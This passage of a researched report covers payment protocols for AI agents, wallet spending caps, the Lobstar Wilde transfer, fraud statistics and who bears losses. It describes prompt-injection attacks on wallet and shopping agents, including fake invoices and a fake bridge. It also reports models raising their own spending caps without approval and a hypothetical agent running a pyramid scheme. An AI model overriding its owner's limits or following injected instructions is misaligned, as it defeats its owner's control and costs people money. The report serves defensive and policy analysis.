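5. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate against the basket and takes the payment. The shop and its payment processor each issue a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the shop's signed statement. If anyone changes an item or the price afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches and the purchase fails, so an approval for $90 shoes can't be used to buy a $900 watch. The signature can come from the person's own key or from the company that provides the agent. In the second case, the shop relies on that company's word that the person approved.

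If a person will be absent when a purchase is made, they sign "open" mandates in advance. These set limits, such as a maximum price, without specifying a basket, and they name the agent's key so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs "closed" mandates for that basket itself. The shop and the payment company then check that the purchase falls within the limits. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. A shop can also return an error that brings the person back to approve the basket, which is one point where they could still stop the purchase.

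All this is good evidence of what the agent bought but weak evidence of what the person meant. Suppose someone wants a waterproof jacket and signs an open mandate for outdoor clothing under $150. Misleading text on a seller's page leads the agent to pick a $149 jacket that isn't waterproof. Every signature is valid and the purchase meets every limit. The person could dispute it only by arguing that the seller misdescribed the jacket, and the mandate doesn't help with that.

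*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of AP2's first version, found that the protocol gives strong guarantees about what an agent executes but does not constrain how it decides. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in the revised version. It catalogued 48 threats, rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated attacks that together covered all eight. An attacker doesn't need to forge a signature if they can change the product data, messages or search results that the agent reads before anyone signs. The researchers ran the attacks on a test system they built themselves, because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. The attacks are feasible, but nobody can say yet how common they will be.

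Better records could narrow the gap a little. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that a person who sets an agent a $3,000 limit for a holiday has agreed to the limit but not to each decision the agent makes. The open standard it describes records the terms the merchant offered and the agent accepted. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, is developing a way for banks and merchants to look up what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

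*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) argues that such a record matters because a dispute can depend on what the shop's page showed the agent. A hotel page may be readable but leave out a compulsory fee, so neither the agent nor a later reviewer can tell whether the booking met the budget. Even a full record only helps to settle the dispute afterwards, and the protocols leave open the legal question of who pays for the agent's error.

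### Stablecoin payments and spending limits

Agents can also pay in stablecoins, which involves far less paperwork. The best-known method is x402. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes it as an open standard that lets websites charge agents. Its name comes from 402, the web's long-unused error code for "payment required". When an agent requests a paid page or service, the website replies with a price and a blockchain address. The agent signs a transfer for that amount and sends its request again, and the website delivers once it has the payment, all without a person needing to take part.

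The signature proves that whoever holds the wallet's key authorised this sum to this address. It doesn't show whether a person saw the price or what the seller promised. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests whether software can detect fraud against agents, notes that checkout systems for ordinary money separate authorisation from payment. A seller who demands the money before delivering stands out in those systems, but sellers who take stablecoins are normally paid first.

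The two approaches can be combined. AP2 includes sample code for a purchase that a person approves and the agent pays for through x402. This provides the missing evidence of approval but not a chargeback.

| Arrangement | What the record proves | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user approved these items, this total and this card | The user can return the goods or, with an eligible reason, dispute the card payment |
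| AP2, person present | The person approved this exact basket and payment | Depends on the payment method; the mandates serve as evidence |
| AP2, person absent | The person approved certain limits, and the purchase fell within them | Depends on the payment method; the mandates serve as evidence |
| x402 with a stablecoin | The wallet's key authorised this sum to this address | The payer gets a refund only if the recipient agrees to send one |

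Since the payer can't count on getting stablecoins back, the main protection is to limit how much the agent can send. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers wallets for agents in which the owner can cap spending per transaction, day, week and month, and list the addresses that the agent may or may not pay. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested one such wallet holding 10 USDC, with caps of 0.01 USDC per transaction and per day, 0.30 per week and 1 per month.

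Each limit prevents a different mistake. A cap of $1 per transaction prevents a single large error, but an agent stuck in a loop could still lose $500 by making 10,000 payments of five cents. A daily cap of $5 would end the loop after 100 payments. Neither cap prevents a small payment to a fraudster, but an allowlist (a list of the only addresses the wallet may pay) would. The agent must also be unable to change the limits. Breckenridge and colleagues found that nine of ten models raised their own spending cap without the owner's approval in at least one run.

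A simpler limit is to give the agent a small balance and nothing else. In July 2026, the crypto payments company MoonPay launched PayBox, a wallet that Claude and ChatGPT users can fill from a bank account or with crypto. Fortune (2026) calls the balance the agent carries a purse of money. If the purse holds $50, no mistake can cost more than $50 unless the owner has it refill automatically or someone else adds money.

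### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens with a paper value of $441,000 by mistake. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had created it and ran it as a personal experiment. Two days earlier, he had given it a wallet with $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million and make no mistakes. Strangers also added money to the wallet. Pash wrote that he cared less about guardrails than about giving the agent desires and autonomy.

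People online soon created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and sent its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began giving small amounts of the token to people who asked for help. One user on X asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle who he claimed had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent tried to send $300 to $320 worth of LOBSTAR, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, but sent all of its roughly 53 million tokens, about 1,400 times the intended amount.

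The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and got around $40,000, or 9% of the paper value, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once. That $40,000 is a better measure of the loss than the paper value of $441,000, because Pash couldn't have sold the whole holding quickly for that much either, and the tokens had cost him nothing.

Accounts differ on how much the agent meant to send. The agent posted that it had meant to send $4, and Marino and Juels put the amount at $100 in a later version of their paper. SolanaFloor's figure is the most plausible because it fits the request for 4 SOL and the agent's earlier gifts.

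The error also has three explanations. Pash wrote that an earlier session had crashed because a tool's name was too long, which stopped the agent from saving its recent memory. The restarted agent had its personality and long-term notes but no memory of owning a large stock of LOBSTAR. It bought a small amount for the gift, checked its balance, mistook the entire balance for the new purchase and sent it all. The OECD's AI-written summary, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, attributes the transfer to a misread request. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt.

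Pash's explanation is the most convincing because it accounts for the exact amount, which a misread request doesn't. But he had a stake in the story, because the attention increased trading in the token, and fees from that trading helped bring the agent's wallet above $300,000 by the end of the weekend. This gives some support to the suspicion of a stunt but doesn't prove it.

If the gift was a mistake, a cap of $500 per transaction would have stopped it, provided that the wallet, not the model, enforced the cap and that it covered every token. Circle's spending caps apply to USDC. The dollar price of a two-day-old token is also unreliable, so a rule that no transfer may exceed 5% of any holding might have worked better. An allowlist would also have blocked the gift, but it would have blocked every other gift to a stranger as well. A timelock would have helped only if Pash had noticed the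 pending transfer. The instruction to make no mistakes had no effect because nothing outside the agent enforced it.

### Prompt injection

Lobstar Wilde made its mistake without an attacker's involvement, but attackers can also try to cause such mistakes through prompt injection. Prompt injection is text placed where an AI system will read it, written to make the system follow an outsider's instructions. It works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text, and can't always tell them apart. A shopping agent reads product pages, reviews and emails that anyone could have written. If the agent can also pay, a successful injection can directly trigger a payment.

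*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested agents that operated a crypto wallet. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku each carried out ten tasks, six of which contained an injection, such as a fake invoice, a fraudulent token giveaway or a demand for an invented fee. Opus went along with one of the six and Haiku with three, though two of Haiku's three results rely on its own account. That is four out of 12 overall, but each model tried each task only once, so the rates are rough. The agents also knew they were working on a test blockchain, which may have made them more careful.

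The attack that fooled both models looked the least suspicious. The documentation that the agents read pointed to a fake bridge, a service that supposedly moves tokens from one blockchain to another. Both proposed depositing the money there, since using a bridge was a normal part of the task. In a scripted version of the same attack, two variants of a check by another language model also let the deposit through. An allowlist blocked it because the address wasn't listed. The study's own guard, which checks what a transaction would do before the wallet signs it, also blocked it.

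The fake bridge resembles the fake Russell & Bromley shops, where an honest-looking request led to a thief's address. A model can learn to ignore suspicious commands, but this kind of fraud contains none. An allowlist doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it blocks every new shop until the owner adds it, which limits an agent whose job is to find new shops.

Shops can mislead an agent without hidden instructions. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tested agents on shopping pages that added items to the basket or changed the price on the way to checkout. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a violation rate of 27% for added items and 90% for changed prices. GPT-5.1 also continued to checkout despite abnormal prices. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A person has a fair chance of catching these errors if a confirmation shows them the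 basket and the total.

The best evidence on agents in general comes from a public competition to attack them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of cases, compared with 1% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Even a 1% rate matters because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a resistant model still needs a spending limit.

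### Does crypto give agents new ways to do harm?

Marino and Juels argue that the danger goes beyond bad payments. In their view, access to crypto and smart contracts creates categorically new ways for AI agents to do harm, which access to ordinary money does not. They base this on four properties of blockchains:

- No bank stands between the payer and the payee, so no institution can be ordered to halt a transaction or freeze an account.
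- Nobody can reverse a transaction or, in most cases, change a smart contract after its release.
- Addresses aren't tied to names, which makes it hard to find out who, or what, is behind them.
- Smart contracts pay automatically, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

Agents make mistakes, sometimes pursue aims their owners didn't intend, and can work fast and in large numbers. Marino and Juels argue that when such agents can use cryptocurrency and smart contracts, the harm they cause is harder to detect, stop and reverse. They give the example of an owner who tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which keeps taking money from victims even after someone discovers the fraud.

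The first property is not absolute. Marino and Juels acknowledge that exchanges and custodial wallets (wallets whose provider holds the keys) can act as control points, and that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, as Tether and Circle do through their blocklists. Sui's validators also froze most of the money stolen from Cetus. These controls matter more for agents than for crypto as a whole, because systems such as x402 and Circle's wallets rely on stablecoins. If the pyramid scheme collected USDC, Circle could freeze its balance so that it couldn't pay anyone, though its code would remain on the blockchain.

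Marino and Juels reply that users can avoid these controls by choosing lax exchanges or by sending money through mixers, which hide where it came from. They also note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite the freezes. Speed is also a problem, since Lobstar Wilde's beneficiary sold everything in 15 minutes.

Whether the harm is "categorically new" depends on the case. For someone whose agent pays the wrong person, an instant bank transfer can be as final as a stablecoin transfer. The claim of novelty is stronger for an agent that holds its own key to bitcoin or ether. A bank can close an account that a customer's agent uses for fraud, but no one can close a blockchain address. Marino and Juels therefore propose testing agents' blockchain abilities before release, building kill switches into the smart contracts that agents create, and adapting fraud detection to look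 for agents.

### What a confirmation catches

A confirmation works well when the mistake is visible on the screen. If Pash had been asked on his phone to approve a gift of 53 million LOBSTAR, worth about $441,000, he would presumably have refused. But a screen that shows only the amount leaving the wallet would make a token approval look harmless.

*ChainClaw* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that simulates each transaction first. It blocks unsafe transfers and abnormal approvals. For the rest, it explains in plain language what the transaction will do and cost before requesting a signature. People who tried the system felt safer and more confident, but that doesn't show that they caught more bad transactions. Someone who feels safer may also read the next explanation less carefully.

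A confirmation is much less useful when everything on the screen looks right. The fake bridge and the fake shop would both have produced an ordinary request with the expected amount. The person can catch the fraud only by checking the address elsewhere, and a confirmation doesn't make them do that.

People may also stop reading the payment requests they are asked to approve. Research on software warnings has repeatedly found that people give a warning less attention the more often they see it. The same probably happens with payment requests, but direct evidence from agent wallets is lacking. Breckenridge and colleagues designed a system to guarantee that a human approves an agent's actions, but they explicitly leave aside whether that human considers the request or rubber-stamps it.

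The number of approval requests is a reason to worry. Someone whose agent makes 20 purchases a week will see more than 1,000 requests a year. If one purchase in 500 is bad, they will approve about 499 good ones for each one they should refuse. In ChatGPT Wallet, they approve purchases with Face ID or a fingerprint, the same gesture that unlocks the phone many times a day. It takes about a second and confirms who is holding the phone, but not that they have read the screen.

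The people most likely to use an AI agent for payments may also be the least likely to check it. PYMNTS reports that only 23% of US consumers trust AI to handle payments. Most early users will probably come from that group, while the sceptical majority, who might read each request carefully, continue to make their own payments.

Asking people for approval less often might keep their attention. The Legal Context Protocol holds only high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. An owner who gets two requests a month has more reason to read them than one who gets 20 a week. A fraudster can stay below the threshold, however, so this works best with a cap on total spending. An execution delay would also fit here, since a purchase unusual enough to need a person's approval may be worth a few hours' thought.

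### Systems that advise but cannot pay

Some developers don't let their AI agents make payments. *Coinvisor* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a chatbot that analyses crypto investments by looking up prices, large transfers, news and flaws in a token's code. Its developers left out the ability to buy or sell because a misunderstood command could cause a permanent loss on a blockchain, so users have to make every transaction themselves.

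This would have prevented Lobstar Wilde's transfer, and an injected instruction can't make Coinvisor pay a thief, but its advice can still be wrong. On a set of 500 investment questions, Coinvisor's model made only 39% of the lookups that experts considered necessary, up from 28% before training. Yet the 20 investors who tried Coinvisor rated its functions at 4.64 out of 5 on average. Users can't easily see which checks are missing from an answer, even though they can judge whether it is clear. They may then send the money themselves, with the same result as if an agent had sent it.

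The separation may not last either. The developers plan to let Coinvisor make transactions once more reliable and secure methods exist.

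## How much is lost, and how much comes back

No official statistic measures how much money people lose by following a chatbot's advice or letting an AI agent pay. The closest substitute is general fraud data, which shows which payment methods account for the largest losses and how much victims get back. Each organisation counts something different, so the figures need careful reading.

### Losses by payment rail

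The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses from internet crime at $20.9 billion, based on about a million complaints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, recorded $15.9 billion in losses from about 3 million reports, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. In Britain, the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, puts total losses at £1.28 billion.

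| 2025 | FBI | FTC | UK Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total losses | $20.9 billion | $15.9 billion | £1.28 billion |
| Crypto | $11.4 billion (54%), in complaints that mention it | Second-largest method by value | No separate figure |
| Bank transfer | No total | Largest method by value; over $4 billion (25%) together with crypto | £681 million (53%) |
| Card | No total | $737 million (5%), including payment apps | £595 million (46%) |
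| Average loss | $20,699 per complaint | About $5,300 per report | £158 per card case, £2,324 per authorised push payment case |

In authorised push payment fraud, the victim is deceived into sending the money themselves. Losses in Britain were £576 million in 2025, up 19% in a year. Thieves who had got into someone's account transferred the other £104 million in the bank-transfer figure.

More than half of the losses reported to the FBI involve crypto, but The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that crypto came second to bank payments in the FTC's data. The difference probably comes from the definitions. The FBI applies its crypto label to any complaint that refers to virtual currency, whereas the FTC asks how the victim paid. Someone who wires $20,000 from a bank to an exchange and then sends bitcoin to a fraudster could reasonably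 answer "bank transfer". The FTC's figures are also incomplete, since roughly 70% of the losses were paid by other methods or came from reports that didn't name a payment method.

The FBI's average loss for a crypto complaint, $62,604, is a poor guide to what a typical victim loses. It includes both 61,559 complaints about investment fraud, with an average loss of about $118,000, and 23,797 about extortion, with an average loss of about $2,700. A median would be more useful. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, from Fraud.org, a US website that collects consumer complaints, gives a median loss of $30,000 for crypto and investment schemes, but this covers only people who chose to complain there.

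Crypto fraud can also be measured from the blockchain. Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, adds up the money sent to addresses it has linked to scams. In January 2026 it counted at least $14 billion for 2025. It expected the figure to pass $17 billion as it identified more scam addresses, because its past estimates had grown by an average of 24% after publication. Chainalysis's total is worldwide, yet it is not far above the $11.4 billion in losses reported to the FBI, mostly by Americans. Either the tracing misses many scams or the FBI's crypto category includes money that never moved as crypto, and probably both are true.

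### How much victims recover

The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze money that victims have sent to fraudsters. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million of that, or 58%. For victims aged 60 and over, the share was 50%.

An ordinary victim shouldn't expect anything like those odds. The frozen money was about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year. The average incident involved almost $300,000, and in the past most involved businesses tricked into paying a fraudster. A freeze also requires a known bank account with money still in it, and freezing the money doesn't yet return it to the victim.

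British victims of authorised push payment fraud lost £576 million and got back £354 million, or 61%. UK Finance's figure combines money that banks recovered from fraudsters' accounts with refunds that banks paid out of their own funds, so it measures something different from the FBI's 58%.

| Type of push payment scam | Lost in 2025 | Returned to victims |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the police or a bank | £55.5 million | 80% |
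| Purchase (goods never arrive) | £118.1 million | 78% |
| Romance | £39.2 million | 67% |
| Advance fee | £58.4 million | 60% |
| Investment | £221.5 million | 48% |
| Impersonating a company's boss | £5.6 million | 20% |

Victims of investment scams did not get back £115 million, about half of all unreturned push payment losses. Bad financial advice from a chatbot is most likely to lead to this kind of loss.

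British banks often quote a higher reimbursement rate, 88%. That figure covers only the first year of the compulsory reimbursement rules and only losses that fall under them. The rules apply to transfers of up to £85,000 between UK accounts. Computer Weekly puts the amount reimbursed at £173 million and describes the rate as 88% of customers. UK Finance describes it as 88% of losses, which is more likely to be right because the Payment Systems Regulator calculates the rate by value. The rules don't cover international payments, where push payment losses rose 40% in 2025, to £70 million.

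Card payments have the best record of refunds. UK Finance expects banks to refund almost all cases of unauthorised card fraud, in which a thief uses someone else's card. But people like Amanda Caswell, who typed her own card details into a fake shop, would need a chargeback, and the British fraud figures don't show how often chargebacks succeed.

The FBI gives no recovery rate for crypto. It reports 10,516 complaints about recovery scams, in which fraudsters offer to retrieve lost crypto, often by posing as lawyers or officials. Losses in those complaints totaled $1.4 billion, including some money the victims had already lost in the first scam.

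### Hours to freeze a payment, months to notice a fraud

Bank transfers are easiest to recover in the first hours, before the fraudster moves the money on. In August 2025, a group of home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster impersonating their lawyers by email. They told their bank, and their real lawyers tried and failed to reach the receiving bank. When the FBI's team contacted that bank, the full amount was still in the account.

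A freeze can also stop later payments. In March 2025, the team froze an account that had received $1.3 million from an elderly house buyer in Missouri. The account's owner, also a fraud victim, had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and queried the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

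These cases show that speed helps, but not by how much. The FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence" but publishes only one overall rate, not broken down by how soon victims reported. As a rough limit, its older guidance restricted the freezing process for international wires to transfers made in the previous 72 hours. Crypto can leave far less time. In the Lobstar Wilde transfer and the theft through ChatGPT's code, the money was gone within half an hour.

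If banks delayed payments by 24 hours, a victim who reported the fraud within that time would do so before the money left. This would suit payments to fake bank officials, which many victims regret as soon as they hang up and call the real bank.

A cooling-off period suits investment fraud much less well. UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise they have been defrauded. They also tend to pay repeatedly, about four times per case in investment scams and almost ten in romance scams. Each payment is another chance to interrupt the fraud, but only if the victim has begun to doubt it.

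In 2025 the FBI's Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 victims of crypto investment fraud, 78% of whom didn't know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved these people $226 million. That estimate depends on a guess about how much more they would have sent, but it suggests that a cooling-off period could work if someone used it to warn the payer. Without a warning, the same wait would probably have changed little for the 78% who didn't know.

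### What the figures record about AI

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, cites a 370% increase in UK reports that identify AI as an enabler of the fraud. The figure comes from the annual assessment by Report Fraud, the national reporting service. It means little without the starting number of reports, since a rise from 10 to 47 and a rise from 100,000 to 470,000 are both increases of 370%.

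The increase starts from a small base. The City of London Police, who lead the national response to fraud, say that reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The police correctly calculate the increase in reports as 395%. The 370% figure could reflect a slightly different count, since 907 reports in the second year would produce it.

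Even £9.6 million is less than 1% of the £1.28 billion that UK Finance counts, though the two sources cover different periods and reports. Some of the increase may also reflect better recording. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud during the second year, and the public had heard more about deepfakes by then. Criminals' use of AI has very probably grown, but these figures can't show how fast.

The FBI began recording AI involvement in 2025 and counted 22,364 complaints that year, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this. The FBI expects the true figure to be higher because many victims don't realise that AI was involved. But the label is loose, since a complaint only has to refer to AI to receive it. The FBI's report also gives the losses involving both AI and crypto as $659 million in one table and $742 million in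 another, although the two figures should match.

The main problem with using these figures to study AI advice is that they cover AI used by fraudsters. The British police describe cloned voices used to get past telephone banking checks and fake videos of celebrities promoting investments. Neither they nor the FBI has a separate category for losses that began when the victim asked their own chatbot for help.

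Suppose someone asks ChatGPT where to buy a Russell & Bromley handbag and pays by bank transfer at a fake shop it suggests. UK Finance would count this as a purchase scam that started online, a category that also includes scams that started on social media or an auction site. The FBI would probably count it as non-delivery. If the victim mentioned ChatGPT, the FBI might also label the complaint as AI-related, but nobody could then separate it from complaints about deepfakes.

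Uswitch's survey results imply that about 1.3 million British adults have lost money through a chatbot's wrong advice, more than a thousand times the 956 reports. Uswitch didn't ask how much people lost, so the number of serious losses could lie almost anywhere between those two figures.

### Unreported fraud, double counting and honest mistakes

Many victims never report a fraud, so all these totals are too low. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) starts from the FBI's data and estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025. Its estimates for crypto ($80.7 billion) and AI-enabled fraud ($6.3 billion) are both about 7.1 times the FBI's figures, so it appears to have multiplied everything by that number.

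Using the same multiplier for every kind of fraud is doubtful. Someone who has lost $100,000 has more reason to contact the FBI than someone who has lost $50, so large losses are probably less under-reported than small ones. The crypto estimate also looks too high beside the $17 billion that Chainalysis expected for the whole world. Chainalysis's tracing does miss scams, but for the estimate to be right, it would have to miss about four-fifths of them even if every victim were American.

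Double counting, in contrast, inflates the totals. The FTC's database takes reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review, and AARP notes that its data overlap with the FBI's. Adding the two agencies' totals, $20.9 billion and $15.9 billion, would therefore count some losses twice. Categories within a single report can also overlap. AARP lists $8.6 billion for investment scams and $11.3 billion for crypto fraud as separate crimes, but $7.3 billion falls into both categories, so the combined loss is about $12.7 billion.

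If a delay would stop one loss in ten, under-reporting means it would save more money than the official totals suggest, provided the unreported losses are similar. Double counting means it would save less. The share of losses a delay would stop matters more, but we can't tell from either problem whether it is one in ten or one in a thousand.

The fraud totals exclude honest mistakes. If an agent misreads a balance and gives away its tokens, or a chatbot recommends a legitimate lending platform that later fails, nobody has committed fraud, so the loss doesn't belong in these statistics. A delay may work better for some of these mistakes than for fraud. A person whose agent is about to send $3,000 instead of $300 needs only a notification and a few minutes to cancel, and no fraudster is urging them to go ahead. A delay is less likely to help with the lending platform, which would still have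 looked like a good idea the day after the payment.

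## Who bears the loss when an AI was involved

When a payment can't be recovered, the customer, a bank, the shop or the company behind the AI has to absorb the loss. American and British payment rules predate AI agents, and under them the outcome depends mostly on whether the customer authorised the payment. The customer usually bears the loss if they did, and the bank usually has to refund them if they didn't.

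| What happened | US bank transfer or debit card | US credit card | UK bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person paid on a chatbot's advice | Customer | Customer, or the merchant if the goods never came or weren't as agreed | Customer, or the banks if a fraudster deceived the customer |
| An agent exceeded its mandate | Probably the customer, until they tell the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments | Probably the customer, with the same exception for goods | Unclear; depends on what the customer consented to |
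| A fraudster tricked the agent | Probably the customer | Probably the customer, with the same exception for goods | Unclear |

The table covers consumers' claims against banks and merchants. A claim against the company that provides the AI is a separate matter.

### A person pays on a chatbot's advice

Someone who sends $5,000 to a lending platform on a chatbot's recommendation has authorised the payment, however bad the advice was. Regulation E, the US federal rule for debit cards and electronic bank transfers, limits a consumer's losses from transfers that other people make without authority. It doesn't cover this loss because the customer made the transfer.

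Regulation Z, the equivalent for credit cards, also lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This covers a swimsuit that never arrives, but it helps much less when a lending platform opens the promised account and fails a year later.

British victims have a better chance of getting their money back if there was a fraud. A shopper who sends a bank transfer to a fake Russell & Bromley site can ask for reimbursement because the site's operators deceived them, even if ChatGPT supplied the link. The shopper has no right to reimbursement if the transfer goes to a genuine business that later collapses.

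None of these rules makes the chatbot's developer pay. The customer would have to sue, for example for negligence, and show that the developer owed them a duty of care despite terms telling users to check the answers. Customers can win more easily against a company whose chatbot gives wrong information about the company's own products. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812, including interest and fees, after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the passenger had asked an airline about its own fares, which is different from asking a general chatbot about another company's lending platform.

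### An agent exceeds its mandate

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent their bank login and tells it to pay household bills of up to $300, and the agent pays $900 for a training course. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The $900 payment seems to meet this definition, since the customer never allowed it.

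However, the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer has given a card, password or other means of access. If that person exceeds their instructions, the consumer is fully liable until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The usual example is a relative who borrows a debit card to withdraw $50 and takes $500. The consumer is liable for the full $500, whereas their loss from a stolen card would be capped at $50 if they reported it promptly.

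The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that a user who hands credentials to a third party, human or AI, is generally responsible for what follows. Goodwin considers this largely settled for AI agents. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, concludes only that the consumer "may be liable".

Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. An agent running on the customer's own laptop is neither, so the exception for people who received a password may not apply to it. The customer would probably still bear the loss, because if no other person made the transfer, a court could decide that the customer made it with a tool.

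Under Regulation Z, a credit card payment is authorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority when the cardholder's own behaviour would lead a reasonable outsider to believe that the agent was allowed to act. A shop that receives valid card details from a recognised shopping agent has good reason to believe this, and it can't see the cardholder's private instruction to spend no more than $300.

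The cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that weren't as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss if the dispute succeeds. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The booking follows every instruction, but the traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition. The airline has a strong defence because it delivered what the agent ordered.

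#### The rule on errors made with electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, offers another possible remedy. It lets an individual escape the effect of an error they made while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", a term that includes an ordinary automated checkout. If someone types 100 instead of 10 and the website gives them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, they can cancel the order if they:

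1. promptly tell the seller about the error and that they did not intend the order;
2. take reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroy it if the seller asks;
3. have not used the goods or benefited from them.

A seller can't remove this right in its terms. But it covers an error "made by the individual", and it is unclear whether this includes an error by the individual's own AI. The model law's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. A customer could therefore argue that the tool's errors are their own and that they may correct them. The seller could reply that the customer typed nothing wrong and chose an unreliable tool.

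Even if the customer wins that argument, the rule may not help, because most online shops show a page for reviewing the order, which probably counts as a chance to correct it. An agent can click through that page in a fraction of a second without its owner seeing it. The rule therefore encourages shops to provide a review page but not a waiting period. The rule also undoes only the order, so the buyer of 100 items would still need the seller to return the money.

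#### Claims against the agent's provider

Statutes contain very little on disputes between the user and the company that provides the agent. Goodwin expects courts to apply general legal principles and look at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. A signed mandate would help to settle whether the $900 course was within the limits. Without one, the customer's bank may know little about the agreement. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

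### A fraudster tricks the agent

RUSI's commentary of 2 December 2026 describes a hypothetical case in which a very small British business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster hides a prompt injection in an emailed invoice to make the agent use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to the fraudster. The owner has not clicked a bad link or approved the payment.

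The business has two possible routes to a refund. Under the first, a bank must promptly refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise. British law defines authorisation as consent, which a customer can give in advance for payments they will never see individually. The bank can therefore argue that the owner consented when they set up the agent. The owner can reply that this consent covered payments to suppliers, not payments made on a stranger's hidden instructions.

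Who bears the loss may depend on how the owner set up the agent. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified account details from permission to choose recipients freely. The owner's case is much stronger if the agent was supposed to pay only known accounts. Under British law, a record that the agent used the correct credentials doesn't necessarily prove consent. But the bank could still refuse to refund an unauthorised payment if the owner had been grossly negligent with their security details, for example by giving the main password to an obscure program.

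The second route is reimbursement for authorised push payment fraud, which has been compulsory since October 2024. It covers consumers, charities and businesses of this size, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. The sending bank may deduct up to £100, so on a £900 invoice the business would get back at least £800.

The scheme covers fraud in which someone manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer" into sending money. Here the fraudster manipulated software, and it is unclear under the rules whether that counts. RUSI concludes that the payment may be too authorised for the rules on unauthorised payments and not human-led enough for the scheme.

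Refusing both claims would be odd. If the same fraudster had fooled a human bookkeeper with a forged invoice, the business could claim even though its owner had never seen the invoice. English courts once had trouble with the idea of deceiving a machine, so Parliament provided in the Fraud Act 2006 that a false statement submitted to an automated system can count as fraud. The Act is criminal law and doesn't decide what a bank owes its customer, but regulators could take the same approach to reimbursement. A Treasury consultation on payments closed on 6 October 2026, and RUSI still described the position as a grey area two months later.

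An American business would probably have less protection than a consumer. Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts, so state commercial law would apply. If the bank and the business have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the business even if nobody authorised it. An AI agent that logs in correctly passes the procedure, even if it is acting on instructions it read in an invoice.

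### What banks and card companies put in their terms

Several large American banks have written their terms so that customers bear the loss as far as the law allows. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November 2026. According to its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and it may block certain tools.

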